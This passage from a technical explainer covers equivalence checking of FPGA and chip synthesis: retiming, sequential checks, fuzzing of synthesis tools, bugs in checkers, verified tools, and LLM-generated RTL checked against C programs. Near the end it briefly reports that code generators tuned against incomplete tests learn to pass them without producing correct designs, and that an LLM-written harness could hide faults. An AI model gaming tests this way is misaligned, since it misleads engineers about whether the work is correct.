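Conventional equivalence checkers require each register in the RTL to have one matching register in the netlist. Synthesis tools for FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) often break this correspondence. An FPGA is a chip that the customer configures after manufacture. It contains a fixed number of look-up tables, registers, memory blocks and multipliers, joined by programmable wires. A look-up table with six inputs stores 64 bits, one for each input combination, so it can compute any function of those inputs.

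### Why the registers change

A clock cycle has to be at least as long as the slowest path between two registers. If a signal passes through 6 nanoseconds of logic before a register and 2 nanoseconds after it, the clock can't run faster than about 167 MHz. In retiming, the tool moves the register so that each side has 4 nanoseconds of logic, and the clock can then reach 250 MHz.

FPGA tools also copy a register that feeds distant parts of the chip, so that each copy can sit near the gates it drives. They merge registers that always hold the same value. They may also change how a controller stores its state. For a controller with four states, they can replace a two-bit number in the RTL with four registers in the netlist, exactly one of which holds a 1 at a time. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the tools also place registers inside memory blocks, and they make such aggressive changes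 to meet design requirements and use more of the device.

Some of this only complicates the matching. For example, Intel (2022) warns users of the synthesis program Synplify that retiming changes register names. But a retimed register may have no corresponding register to match.

### Two registers against one

The smallest example has two registers that feed an AND gate. Retiming moves them forward across the gate, which leaves one register behind it:

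```verilog
module original (input clk, a, b, output y);
  reg ra, rb;
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    ra <= a;
    rb <= b;
  end
  assign y = ra & rb;
endmodule

module retimed (input clk, a, b, output y);
  reg r;
  always @(posedge clk)
    r <= a & b;
  assign y = r;
endmodule
```

A conventional checker can pair only the output `y`. It treats the unmatched registers as inputs that can have any value, tries ra = rb = 1 with r = 0, and reports a difference.

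To rule out this combination, the checker needs an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the two circuits can reach together. Here it is r = ra AND rb. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, list three conditions for a proof by induction:

1. The invariant holds at the start. If all three registers start at 0, it does, because 0 AND 0 is 0.
2. If the invariant holds in one cycle, it holds in the next. After a clock edge, ra equals the old a, rb equals the old b, and r equals a AND b, so r = ra AND rb again.
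3. The invariant makes the outputs equal. The original outputs ra AND rb and the retimed circuit outputs r.

The two circuits therefore agree in every cycle, for every sequence of inputs.

Now suppose ra and rb start at 1 and r starts at 0. The first condition fails, and so does equivalence:

| Cycle | ra | rb | Original y | r | Retimed y | Inputs a, b for the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
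| 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | **0** | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | any |

The difference disappears after one clock edge, since the new register values depend only on a and b. That one cycle can still do lasting damage if, for example, `y` triggers a memory erase elsewhere on the chip.

The remedy is to start r at 1, because 1 AND 1 = 1. When a tool moves registers forward, it can always calculate the new starting values from the old ones this way. Moving registers backward is harder. Suppose one register stores x, another stores NOT x, and both start at 1. A tool could replace them with a single register that stores x, followed by an inverter for the second signal. But no starting value of that register makes both signals 1.

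Some chips reach their starting state by running through a sequence of inputs, and a longer sequence can clear wrong values. Jiang (2005), in *On Some Transformation Invariants Under Retiming and Resynthesis*, showed that retiming alone never requires more extra cycles than the chip has registers. For a million registers and a 1 GHz clock, that limit is about a millisecond. If the tool alternates between retiming and rewriting the logic, no such fixed limit exists.

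Finding the invariant also gets harder in longer circuits. If the example has a second stage of registers, the original circuit delays both inputs twice before the AND gate (ra feeds sa, and rb feeds sb), and the retimed circuit delays the result twice (r feeds s). The outputs match if s = sa AND sb. But this condition alone fails the second test because it allows ra = rb = 1 with r = 0, which would make the outputs differ in the next cycle. The proof works only if the checker adds the condition r = ra AND rb.

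### Checking two machines over time

Sequential equivalence checking compares designs whose registers do not correspond one to one. The checker joins both designs in a miter and treats the result as one machine, whose state is the values of all the registers in both designs. The designs are equivalent if no input sequence can take this machine from its starting state to a state where the miter outputs 1.

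In the small example, three registers have eight possible combinations of values. Starting from all zeros, the combined machine can reach only the four that satisfy r = ra AND rb. A checker could find these by listing every state that can follow the starting state, then every state that can follow those, until no new ones appear. With 100 registers in each design, however, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations. Decision diagrams can sometimes represent such sets compactly, but checkers usually have to simplify the problem first. Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues, in *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations*, describe a check at IBM that started with 157,359 registers. Their program reduced this to 94 before searching the reachable states.

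A bounded check avoids this search by making one copy of the logic for each of the first k cycles and connecting the copies in a chain. The chain has no registers, so a SAT solver can look for an input sequence that produces a difference. Any difference it finds is real. If it finds none, the designs agree for the first k cycles, but a 100-cycle check would miss a fault that appears only when a ten-bit counter reaches 1,023. When IBM's program fails to find a full proof, it can report this kind of partial result and the number of cycles it covers.

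Induction covers all cycles, provided the checker can find an invariant. Baumgartner and colleagues' program starts by simulating both designs and noting which pairs of signals always seem to be equal. It assumes that all these pairs are equal and tries to prove that each stays equal. If it can't prove this for a pair, it drops that pair and starts again without it. Other proofs may have depended on the dropped pair, so one failure can lead to more and leave the whole check inconclusive.

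Combinational equivalence checking is co-NP-complete, as explained earlier, while sequential equivalence checking is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in co-NP, though nobody has proved it. In practice, a counterexample for combinational circuits is a single input, but one for sequential circuits can be a very long series of inputs. For example, two small designs with 64-bit counters may differ only when the count reaches its maximum, which takes about 585 years at 1 GHz.

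According to Seufert and Scholl, testing whether a given invariant satisfies the conditions for induction is no harder in this sense than a combinational check. The extra difficulty is in finding the invariant. If a tool has only retimed a circuit, a checker can reconstruct the moves and derive the invariant quickly. Rewriting the logic removes the evidence needed to reconstruct them. Jiang proved that after an unknown series of retiming and rewriting steps, the check is as hard as sequential equivalence checking in general, which disproved an earlier conjecture. With a complete record of the steps, it is only as hard as a combinational check.

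### Optimizations that engineers did without

Many chip makers required a combinational check, so their synthesis tools had to leave the registers in place. Engineers who wanted to move a register had to do it in the RTL and then repeat the functional tests. Baumgartner and colleagues wrote in 2006 that design teams accepted some inefficiency to avoid introducing bugs late in a project. Jiang gave verification and starting values as the reasons synthesis flows rarely combined retiming with rewriting. Mishchenko and Brayton likewise said in *Recording Synthesis History for Sequential Verification* (2008) that strong sequential optimizations were hard to verify, so engineers did not apply them.

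These researchers were all developing better methods for the problem, and none of them counted the projects affected, but they agree on the reason. In about 2024, *Enabling Scalable Sequential Synthesis and Formal Verification in an Industrial Flow*, a Synopsys paper by Testa, Marakkalage and colleagues, still reported that commercial tools mostly did only combinational optimization, with special support for a few exceptions such as retiming and clock gating.

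Their paper also gives an idea of what was lost as a result. They added sequential optimization to a commercial synthesis flow and compared the results after layout with those of the original flow on ten industrial designs. The optimizer merged registers and gates that had equal values in every reachable state, and removed logic that could never affect an output.

| Change from the original flow | Average | Largest improvement |
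|---|---|---|
| Area | −2.0% | −3.6% |
| Power | −1.9% | −5.4% |
| Synthesis and layout time | +1.2% | not applicable |

Speed hardly changed on average. The vendor reported these figures for its own software, and the extra time does not include the equivalence check. The figures also don't measure what FPGA users lose by switching off retiming, because the designs used conventional cell libraries and the optimizer was mainly meant to save area and power. For those ten designs, at least, the loss was small enough that a cautious team could reasonably have accepted it.

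FPGA users can make a similar choice through compiler settings. Intel's *Prevent Register Optimizations*, a help page for its FPGA software, describes options that stop the compiler from merging, duplicating or retiming registers. It recommends them for preventing unwanted register changes, and verification is only one possible reason to do so. Altera, an FPGA maker, instructs users to turn off incremental compilation before checking a netlist with Conformal.

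Many FPGA teams accept the optimizations and skip the equivalence check. Semiconductor Engineering says equivalence checkers are much less common in FPGA projects than in custom-chip projects, partly because engineers expect to fix bugs by reprogramming the device. EE Times' *Compiling FPGA netlists for formal verification* (2006) argues that an error found late can still be very expensive, especially once the circuit boards are in production. Even so, FPGA teams accepted some of the most aggressive optimizers with less proof than custom-chip teams demanded from simpler ones, which is strong evidence against the claim that engineers accept synthesis only when an equivalence checker can confirm the result.

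Some of the checking may happen before the FPGA team receives its software. In the comments under Semiconductor Engineering's *Tech Talk*, Tobias Welp of OneSpin claimed that the major FPGA tool makers use his company's checker for quality assurance, but said this protects a customer only if the tool maker's tests include the features that the customer's design uses. Patrick Lehmann, a reader, commented that most faults arise when a tool first translates the RTL into a netlist. He knew of only one from optimization in eight years, though his count includes only the bugs he heard about. If he is right, switching off optimizations prevents few bugs, but it allows a simpler check that makes the others easier to find.

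### Checking in smaller steps

Jiang recommended recording each transformation or running an equivalence check after every step. Mishchenko and Brayton proposed a format for such a record and reported that it made checks of large designs faster and more reliable.

Testa and colleagues built a version of this into Synopsys's tools. For each region it optimizes sequentially, the synthesis tool saves the netlist before and after the change, along with the registers' starting values. A combinational checker first verifies the "before" netlist against the reference. A sequential checker then compares the two netlists for that region. If they match, the "after" netlist becomes part of the reference, and the combinational check continues with the rest of the design. The default checker could not verify the optimized designs, but the new method proved all ten equivalent.

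The checker confirms the synthesis tool's hints before using them, which protects against the kind of faulty record described in the previous section. Starting values may still be a weak point, because some registers have no reset signal, so the RTL doesn't determine how they start. Testa and colleagues' synthesis tool chooses 0 or 1 for these registers, depending on which allows more simplification, and the checker has to assume the same value. If a register in the finished chip can start with the other value, the proof does not cover the resulting behavior.

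### Sequential checkers in use

IBM mainly used its sequential checker, SixthSense, to compare two versions of the RTL. Its engineers made most sequential changes by hand, proved that the new RTL matched the old, and then used a combinational checker to compare the new RTL with the netlist. This let them move registers and still use the simpler check after synthesis.

Baumgartner and colleagues report three examples. The register counts leave out some memories.

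| Design | Registers before | Registers after | Some of the changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector and floating-point unit | 82,151 | 82,165 | test and debug logic, timing, new register types | 1.4 hours |
| Instruction unit | 132,081 | 109,493 | debug logic, reorganized blocks, clock gating | 0.7 hours |
| 64-bit multiplier | 1,623 | 2,145 | retiming, different handling of signs | 6.1 hours |

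The vector unit's totals are almost identical, but 17,062 of its registers had no counterpart in the other version. The multiplier was by far the smallest design but took the longest to check, which fits the trouble combinational checkers have with multipliers.

Intel used the same approach for graphics chips. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014) explains that Intel's engineers often moved logic across registers to fix slow paths, and sometimes introduced bugs. For arithmetic operations, Intel had been repeating a set of formal proofs that took three to five days on ten machines. Once a version had passed these proofs, engineers could instead compare new RTL with it, which took less than an hour on one machine. Intel's tools had size limits, so engineers proved large blocks separately and left them out of the check of the whole design.

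Sequential checks need more help from the user than combinational ones. If a new version adds a pipeline stage, its results arrive a cycle later, and the user has to specify the delay. If clock gating lets an output hold a meaningless value while a unit is idle, the user has to exclude those cycles. Excluding too many cycles can hide a real error, as with the constraints that AMD's engineers wrote.

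The checkers are also more complicated. Baumgartner and colleagues sometimes had to combine dozens of methods to solve one problem, including retiming. A mistake in the checker's retiming could therefore invalidate its verdict on the retiming it was checking. Seufert and Scholl wrote a checker that outputs its final invariant as a certificate. If it has retimed the circuits to simplify the proof, it translates the invariant back to the original ones. A separate program can then test the three conditions for induction without relying on the checker. On a selection of retimed and rewritten circuits, their checker clearly outperformed rIC3, a leading general-purpose program that also produces certificates. It was competitive with ABC's sequential checker, which doesn't produce them.

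### When the reference is a program

Some FPGA and chip designers start from a C program instead of RTL. C has no clock, so the synthesis tool has to decide what happens in each cycle. For a program that multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products, the tool can build four multipliers and finish in one cycle, or build one and use it for four cycles. Neither circuit has registers that correspond to anything in the C program, and its outputs can't be compared with the program's cycle by cycle.

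The checker can instead compare complete transactions, from the arrival of the inputs to the final result. For the circuit with one multiplier, it copies the logic four times, once for each cycle, and compares the final sum with the result of the C program. This method requires knowing how many cycles to allow, and it covers only transactions that begin in the assumed starting state. If the circuit doesn't clear its sum between transactions, the second result is wrong even though the first is correct. To cover every transaction, the checker must also prove that each one leaves the circuit ready for the next.

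Synopsys and Cadence both sell checkers that compare C or C++ with RTL. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that also accepts PyTorch, a Python framework for neural networks, and Chisel, a language for generating hardware. The tool translates each description into a common format, expands designs with registers over a fixed number of cycles, builds a miter and passes it to a solver. It is meant for arithmetic and similar data processing, and Zhu and colleagues recommend other methods for circuits that mainly control the order of events.

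In one test, Zhu and colleagues compared a C++ program that sorts eight numbers with a Chisel circuit that uses a different sorting algorithm. EquivFusion proved that the two gave the same results, and it detected the difference when the researchers reversed the sorting order in the C++ version. A combinational checker for netlists would find few shared signals in these designs because they don't have a common origin.

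EquivFusion also compared a PyTorch calculation with a netlist that Yosys had synthesized from handwritten Verilog. Both multiplied two pairs of eight-bit numbers and added the products. EquivFusion proved them equivalent when the output had eight bits, but found a difference when it had 32. The Verilog extended its intermediate results to more bits in a way that the PyTorch version did not. This doesn't affect the lowest eight bits of a sum or product, so the eight-bit comparison could not detect the difference.

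Both examples are small, and Zhu and colleagues give no run times. The circuits appear to have no registers, so neither example tests how well the tool handles timing that a synthesis program has added.

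## Random tests of FPGA synthesis tools: how often they err and who checks the checker

FPGA teams that skip the equivalence check rely on the synthesis tool to produce a correct netlist. Herklotz and Wickerson, who found the three-bit Yosys bug, tested five tools with their program Verismith, which writes random Verilog, runs a synthesis tool on it and checks whether the netlist is equivalent to the Verilog. In 18,000 hours of processor time, Verismith found wrong netlists from every tool except Intel's Quartus Prime.

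### How Verismith finds a bug

Random text is almost never valid Verilog, so Verismith builds each program line by line and keeps a list of the signals it has already defined. It avoids operations whose result Verilog leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or selecting a bit beyond the end of a word. A synthesis tool may choose any value for these results, so a difference from the original design would not prove a bug. Verismith also joins all the internal registers and wires into one long output, so an error anywhere in the circuit becomes visible.

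A failing program may have hundreds of lines, but only a few of them trigger the bug. To find them, Verismith deletes half of the program and runs synthesis and the equivalence check again. If the bug has disappeared, it deletes the other half instead. It does this with whole modules, then with statements, then with parts of expressions. In a trial on 30 failing programs, the reduction took two minutes on average. Programs that had produced a wrong netlist shrank to a median of 11 lines.

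One of these short programs exposed a bug in Vivado, the synthesis tool from the FPGA maker Xilinx (now part of AMD). The program compares a two-bit input with `-1'b1`, a one-bit 1 with a minus sign. Under Verilog's rules, the tool should widen the 1 to 01 and then negate it, which gives 11. Vivado instead widened the 1 to 11 and negated that to get 01, so the netlist responded to the wrong input.

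### Failures by tool

| Tool | Programs tested | Wrong netlists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 7,164 | 27.1% |
| Yosys, development version | 51,000 | 7,224 | 14.2% |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 611 | 2.31% |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 1,134 | 2.36% |
| XST 14.7 (Xilinx's older tool) | 47,992 | 539 | 1.12% |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0 | 0% |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 17 | 39.5% |

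Vivado also crashed on 566 programs. Herklotz and Wickerson reported 11 bugs to developers. Seven produced wrong netlists (four in Yosys and three in Vivado), three caused crashes, and one was in a simulator. By the time the paper appeared, the open-source developers had fixed all six bugs in their tools, most of the Yosys ones within a day. Xilinx had confirmed its five and planned to fix them in a later version.

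### Why these are not error rates for ordinary designs

Yosys 0.8 failed on about a quarter of the random programs, but that doesn't mean it got a quarter of its users' designs wrong. One bug can cause thousands of failures if the random programs often contain the code that triggers it. All 17 failures of Quartus Prime Lite came from `$signed`, a function that makes Verilog treat a value as a signed number. When the researchers removed `$signed` from Verismith, the program generator, Quartus passed all 137 further tests. Its 39.5% failure rate therefore mostly reflects how often Verismith generated `$signed`.

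The failure rate also depends on program length. Suppose each line has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering a bug. A 100-line program then fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, and a 700-line program with probability 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%, even though the synthesis tool is equally reliable in both cases. Random code also combines operations in ways that few engineers would, and the long output of Verismith's programs exposes errors that might never reach an output of a normal design.

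Other features of the tests may also make the tools look more reliable than they are. Verismith left out division in most runs because the circuits took too long to check. For Quartus Prime, the researchers had to switch off some optimizations that used encrypted components. Quartus Prime had no failures in 80,300 programs, so we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about one in 27,000, but only for programs of this kind and with those optimizations off.

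A newer release of a synthesis tool can fail more often than an older one. Herklotz and Wickerson ran 703 programs through four releases of Vivado from 2016 to 2018. The 2017 release failed on more of them than the 2016 releases did, and all four releases failed on 15.

The tests show that widely used tools sometimes turn valid Verilog into wrong netlists, but they don't measure how often this happens to engineers. Herklotz and Wickerson found it hard to say whether the bugs they found matter in practice. Their only direct evidence was a comment from a user on Xilinx's forum, who thought one of the Vivado bugs looked "rather critical".

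### Later tests of synthesis tools

In *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that Verismith's programs are too simple to reach deeper bugs. Their tool, VERMEI, starts with a program that synthesizes correctly and simulates it to find code that has no effect on the output. It then deletes some of this code or inserts fragments modelled on more than 24,000 existing designs. These changes shouldn't affect what the circuit does, so if the netlists of the two versions behave differently, the synthesis tool has probably made a mistake.

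Between December 2023 and May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported 15 bugs in the latest versions of Yosys, Vivado and Quartus. The developers confirmed nine as new, already knew about four, and were still investigating two. Six of the nine new bugs produced wrong netlists, four of them in Vivado. The only Quartus bug was already known. In the same testing time, Verismith found four bugs, all already known.

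VERMEI depends on simulation both to find inactive code and to compare the netlists. Code that does nothing in a simulation could still matter for other inputs, and changing it would then alter the circuit and cause a false alarm. The developers' confirmations are therefore better evidence than the number of reports.

### Errors after synthesis

After synthesis, a place-and-route program assigns each part of the netlist to a location on the FPGA and chooses the wires that connect the parts. It often optimizes the logic again, after engineers have finished most of their verification. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026) knew of no earlier study that had tested these programs for correctness when they wrote *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*.

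Their tool, FUZNET, generates random netlists directly, because the netlists that synthesis tools produce have already tested place-and-route programs well. It compares the netlist before and after place-and-route. A SAT solver looks for a difference first. If it doesn't prove the netlists equivalent, FUZNET simulates both with 100,000 random inputs. These are the results for 57,316 netlists in Vivado 2024.2:

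| Outcome | Netlists |
|---|---|
| Vivado crashed, rejected the netlist or ran out of time | 1,559 |
| Solver proved equivalence | 3,475 |
| Simulation found no difference, but there was no proof | 49,897 |
| Not equivalent | 1,904 |
| Simulator failed | 481 |

The 1,904 failures revealed only two distinct bugs. In the first, Vivado changed one input of a look-up table from a constant 1 to a constant 0. That can be harmless if the tool rearranges the table's contents to match, but this circuit kept loading new contents while it ran, so the netlists behaved differently. AMD confirmed the bug and fixed it in Vivado 2025.2. In the second, Vivado wired an output of an adder component directly to one of the circuit's inputs. AMD had received a report of this bug but had not confirmed it when the paper went to press.

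The study presumed from simulation, without proof, that 87% of the netlists were correct. Cosgrove and colleagues note that the solver found every bug first, and that simulation never revealed one after the solver had run out of time. They suggest that the solver finds real differences quickly. But simulation can miss rare differences, so some of the unproved netlists could still be wrong. The method also can't detect placement and wiring errors, such as two signals assigned to the same wire.

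### Faults in the checking programs

Each of these studies used software to check other software. Verismith's equivalence check used Yosys to translate the Verilog program and the netlist into a form a solver could read. When Verismith tested Yosys itself, a bug in that translation could affect both sides of the comparison. If Yosys had Vivado's bug and widened `1'b1` to 11, it would build a netlist that responds to the wrong input. It would then misread the original program in the same way, and the check would report that the two match. The check could still find bugs in optimizations that Yosys applied only during full synthesis.

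In an experiment on checking times, about 5% of checks reached the 15-minute limit without a verdict. The share rose to 29% when the researchers combined all the output bits into one with XOR. Quartus Prime Lite sometimes needed the outputs combined this way because it had to fit each design onto a real FPGA with a limited number of pins.

Verismith also used a simulator, Icarus Verilog, to confirm its counterexamples. Icarus gave wrong results for 616 of 26,400 programs because of a bug that its developers later fixed. A faulty simulator can make a real counterexample look like a false alarm. Cosgrove and colleagues suspect that the simulator they used, Verilator, also has a bug, which would explain some of its crashes.

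Commercial equivalence checkers have had bugs too. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues (2024) tested three, which licence terms prevented them from naming. These tools compare RTL with programs in SystemC, an extension of C++ for describing hardware, rather than with netlists.

The test programs had no inputs, so each always produced the same number. Pardalos and colleagues ran each program to find that number, then used the checker to test whether the program was equivalent to a circuit that outputs it. If the checker wrongly reported a mismatch, its counterexample showed a different number as the program's output. They then gave the checker a circuit that outputs this wrong number, and it reported that the program and the circuit were equivalent. This turned false alarms into false proofs, which are much more dangerous.

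One program stores −1 as 1111111100, a ten-bit number whose last two bits hold the fraction. It then converts the value to an eight-bit whole number. The conversion should drop the fraction bits, leaving 11111111, or 255. The checker instead kept the lowest eight bits, 11111100, so it accepted a circuit that outputs 252.

The study found 16 bugs, nine of which caused the checker to wrongly report equivalence. The vendors confirmed 12 of the 16, including seven of those nine. Every bug came from a combination of language features, so testing one feature at a time would have missed them all. The programs had no inputs, which left the checkers little to search for. The examples in the paper are errors in interpreting the program, not in the proof.

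### Shared code and a shared reading of the language

A checker is a useful safeguard only if it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the synthesis tool. One engineer who wrote to DeepChip worried about this because Synopsys sold both Formality and Design Compiler. Golson called the idea that the two shared code an "old canard". He wrote that it might have been true long ago, but that the critical code was now separate and written by different people. He offered no evidence for this, and as a user he could not inspect the source code.

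Golson was glad that Formality and Design Compiler had some parts in common, such as the display of circuit diagrams. Formality could also read Design Compiler's cell library directly, while Design VERIFYer needed the separate models that engineers used for simulation. Sharing a library saves work, but an error in it can affect both programs. If the library describes a NAND cell as an AND gate, the synthesis tool will use the cell in the wrong places and the checker will pass the result. Golson's remedy was to compare the library with the simulation models first.

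Two programs with no common code can still share a misunderstanding of Verilog. For example:

```verilog
always @(a)
  y = a & b;
```

In simulation, this code updates `y` only when `a` changes. Synthesis tools usually ignore the list in brackets and build an ordinary AND gate, which also responds to `b`. An equivalence checker that follows the same convention will pass the netlist, even though the gates don't behave as the RTL did in simulation.

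The language standard doesn't always settle such questions. In *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog*, Lööw (2025) found that the standard contradicts both itself and common practice, even in the part of the language that engineers use to describe hardware. Two careful teams may therefore read the same line differently, or both follow a convention that the standard doesn't support.

### Using a second tool

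The simplest remedy is to repeat the check with another developer's tool. For Yosys, Herklotz and Wickerson suggest comparing its netlist with one that another synthesis tool made from the same program. Yosys then reads only the two netlists, which should avoid the bug that made it misread the original Verilog.

The benefit of a second checker depends on how many errors the two checkers share. Suppose each wrongly passes one bad netlist in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will pass the same bad netlist about once in a million. If a tenth of each checker's errors come from a shared misreading, both will pass about one in 10,000, or 100 times as many.

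Golson's comparison of Formality and Design VERIFYer gives an idea of the work and expense of using two checkers. An engineer has to set up both, and Design VERIFYer needed two licences, one to prepare a design and one to check it. The slower tool may also fail on difficult designs, as Design VERIFYer did on some of Golson's, and engineers might most want a second check on those designs. If the two tools' results differ, an engineer also has to find out which is right.

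### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by simulating it. For a verdict of "equivalent", a SAT solver can record the intermediate results that led it to a contradiction, and a much simpler program can check that record.

The proof for the repaired three-bit circuit from the worked example has only two lines. The first establishes that r must be 0, and the second that the clauses contradict each other.

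To check the first line, the program assumes the opposite, r = 1, and fills in only the values that the clauses force. It reaches the first contradiction in the worked example, so it can add r = 0 to its list of facts. To check the second line, it fills in the values that r = 0 forces and reaches the other contradiction.

The proof checker never has to guess, whereas the solver had to choose a value for r and backtrack. The checker always finishes, because each forced value removes a variable from the remaining clauses. Bryant, Setzer and colleagues (2025; not the Bryant who developed decision diagrams) wrote a checker of this kind for the solver Z3 and formalized it in Rocq, formerly called Coq. Rocq is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic.

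The solver needs extra time and storage to record the proof, especially for circuits with long chains of XOR gates. The proof also covers only the clauses, so if another program mistranslated the Verilog into those clauses, the proof is valid but applies to the wrong circuit.

Vera, an equivalence checker, covers more of this process. In *Testing and verifying the tools of hardware design*, Wickerson (2025) says his group built Vera in Coq and proved the whole checker correct. Vera turns the comparison into a problem for an outside solver, and a Coq extension called SMTCoq checks the solver's answer. In preliminary tests, Vera proved 44 of 60 benchmark circuits equivalent within a few minutes. It can certify equivalence only under its own definition of Verilog, so the contradictions Lööw found in the standard are a problem here too.

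### Proving the synthesis tool correct

Another approach is to prove once that a synthesis tool always preserves the circuit's function. *Lutsig* (Lööw, 2021) presents a Verilog synthesis tool of that name, written in the proof assistant HOL4. It lets a designer prove a property of the Verilog and then transfer it to an FPGA netlist. Without such a tool, the proof covers only the Verilog. An earlier correctness proof by Lööw and colleagues, for a processor called Silver, had to assume that the FPGA tools contained no bugs.

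Lööw says that Lutsig handles only a small part of Verilog. Its tests also use an unverified program to read Verilog files, according to *Verilog development and verification project for HOL4*, the page that hosts its code. An error in that program would give Lutsig the wrong design to translate.

Vericert, a tool that turns C programs into Verilog, gives a better idea of the effort required. Wickerson reports that it took 1.5 person-years and consists of 3,000 lines of program and 8,000 lines of proof. His group also tested it on 155,267 random C programs and found a bug in the code that writes out the finished Verilog, a part the proof didn't cover. After the group fixed the bug, the tests found no more errors.

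Vericert's circuits are also slower. Herklotz, Pollard and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis*, found that they ran at about a tenth of the speed of circuits from an existing optimizing tool, or about half the speed for programs without division. Verified tools lag partly because each new optimization needs its own proof. In his doctoral thesis, Herklotz Grave (2024) added a way of running more operations in parallel and proved it correct. This reduced the gap, but the circuits were still 3.6 times slower than those of Bambu, another existing tool, with its optimizations on.

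### Checking each translation instead of the translator

In 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed translation validation as an alternative to proving a translator correct. A separate program compares each output with its input and accepts the output only if it can prove that the two are equivalent. An equivalence check after synthesis works the same way.

A correctness proof for a synthesis tool T has to show that T(s) is equivalent to s for every valid RTL description s. Translation validation needs only a checker V that never accepts a pair that isn't equivalent. If V accepts s and T(s), the netlist T(s) is correct, even if T would produce a wrong one for some other design. The developers of T can therefore change it without a new proof, and V can check the output of a commercial tool whose code is secret.

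Unlike a one-time proof that the synthesis tool is correct, this check takes time on every run, and it can be inconclusive. V must also be trustworthy, but it may be easier to prove correct than the synthesis tool because it doesn't have to find a good circuit. The SAT solver's proof checker works on the same principle.

Lutsig uses both methods. Lööw proved its main synthesis algorithm correct in advance, but the step that fits the logic into an FPGA's look-up tables relies on translation validation. There are many ways to divide the logic among the tables, and the program that searches for a good one doesn't need to be proved correct. If it makes a mistake, the check rejects the result, and the user gets no verified netlist until someone fixes the program or changes the design.

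## Hardware written by language models with an equivalence check in the loop

Translation validation does not depend on how the translator works, so the translator can even be a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text and code. A language model has no fixed rewriting rules that its developers could prove correct, and it may write different RTL for the same request, so every result needs its own check.

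Most systems that generate RTL with language models check it by simulation and let the model revise the design until it passes. According to *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026), 44.2% of the designs that passed a widely used benchmark's tests failed formal verification. Some tests check almost nothing, and *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark built from small chip projects, found that 95–97% of the generated code that compiled also passed the projects' own tests. Generators tuned against incomplete tests can learn to pass them without producing correct designs.

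### From a C program to checked RTL

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, replaced the tests with an equivalence check. Their reference is a C program, which many chip companies already write to define what an arithmetic circuit should compute. The system works in four steps:

1. A C compiler finds out which functions in the program depend on which others. The system makes each function a separate task, and the language model GPT-4.1 writes a short specification for it.
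2. A newer model, GPT-5, writes an RTL module for each function, starting with those that depend on no others. For later modules, it can use the ones that have already passed the check.
3. GPT-5 also writes a harness, which gives the C function and the RTL the same inputs and asserts that their outputs are equal. If the module contains registers, the harness specifies how many clock cycles the result takes.
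4. The checker hw-cbmc compares the two. If they differ, the system trims the counterexample to the relevant function and signals, and GPT-4.1 writes a patch. GPT-5 takes over after five unsuccessful repairs, and the system gives up after 20.

Li and colleagues ran this process 20 times on each of 23 modules for floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Of the 460 runs, 227 passed on the first attempt and 442 passed in the end. The table shows eight of the modules. FP16 is a standard 16-bit format, and HiFloat8 is an 8-bit format for Huawei's AI chips.

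| Module | Passed at first | Passed after repairs | Lines of RTL, with the modules it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, adding magnitudes | 35% | 85% | 576 |
| FP16, subtracting magnitudes | 5% | 95% | 700 |
| FP16 adder | 65% | 100% | 1,130 |
| FP16 multiplier | 15% | 95% | 566 |
| HiFloat8 adder | 70% | 100% | 818 |
| HiFloat8 adder with registers | 20% | 70% | 982 |
| HiFloat8 multiplier | 95% | 100% | 684 |
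| HiFloat8 multiplier with registers | 60% | 80% | 757 |

These rates assume that the modules underneath are already correct. The FP16 adder's own module has only about 46 lines but relies on the first two modules in the table, so an attempt at the complete adder would succeed at most 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%, of the time. Splitting the task still helped, because no attempt succeeded within about 30 repairs when the models received the whole adder at once, with the C program as ordinary text.

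### Why an unreliable generator is acceptable

On one HiFloat8 module, repairs guided by counterexamples raised the success rate from 15% to 95%. Without counterexamples it reached only 55%.

Generating a new design each time might have worked about as well as repair. If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 21 attempts passes is 1 − 0.85²¹, or about 97%. This estimate is rough because the 15% comes from three successes in 20 runs. For the module that subtracts magnitudes, where only one first attempt in 20 passed, the same calculation gives 66%, while repair reached 95%.

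Both strategies depend on a check that never accepts a faulty design. Suppose a generator is right 5% of the time, and the check is a test suite that passes one faulty design in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, the tests would pass all 50 correct designs and 95 of the 950 faulty ones, so only about a third of the accepted designs would be correct. An equivalence checker that works properly would accept only the 50 correct designs. The generator's mistakes would still waste time and computing power, but none would end up in an accepted design.

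The harness is a weak point in this argument because the language model writes it too. If the harness compares only some of the output bits, or assumes that an input is always zero, faulty RTL can pass. Li and colleagues gave the model example harnesses to make such errors less likely, but examples don't guarantee that a new harness is correct. AMD's engineers had to prove their constraints for the same reason.

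### Correct but slow

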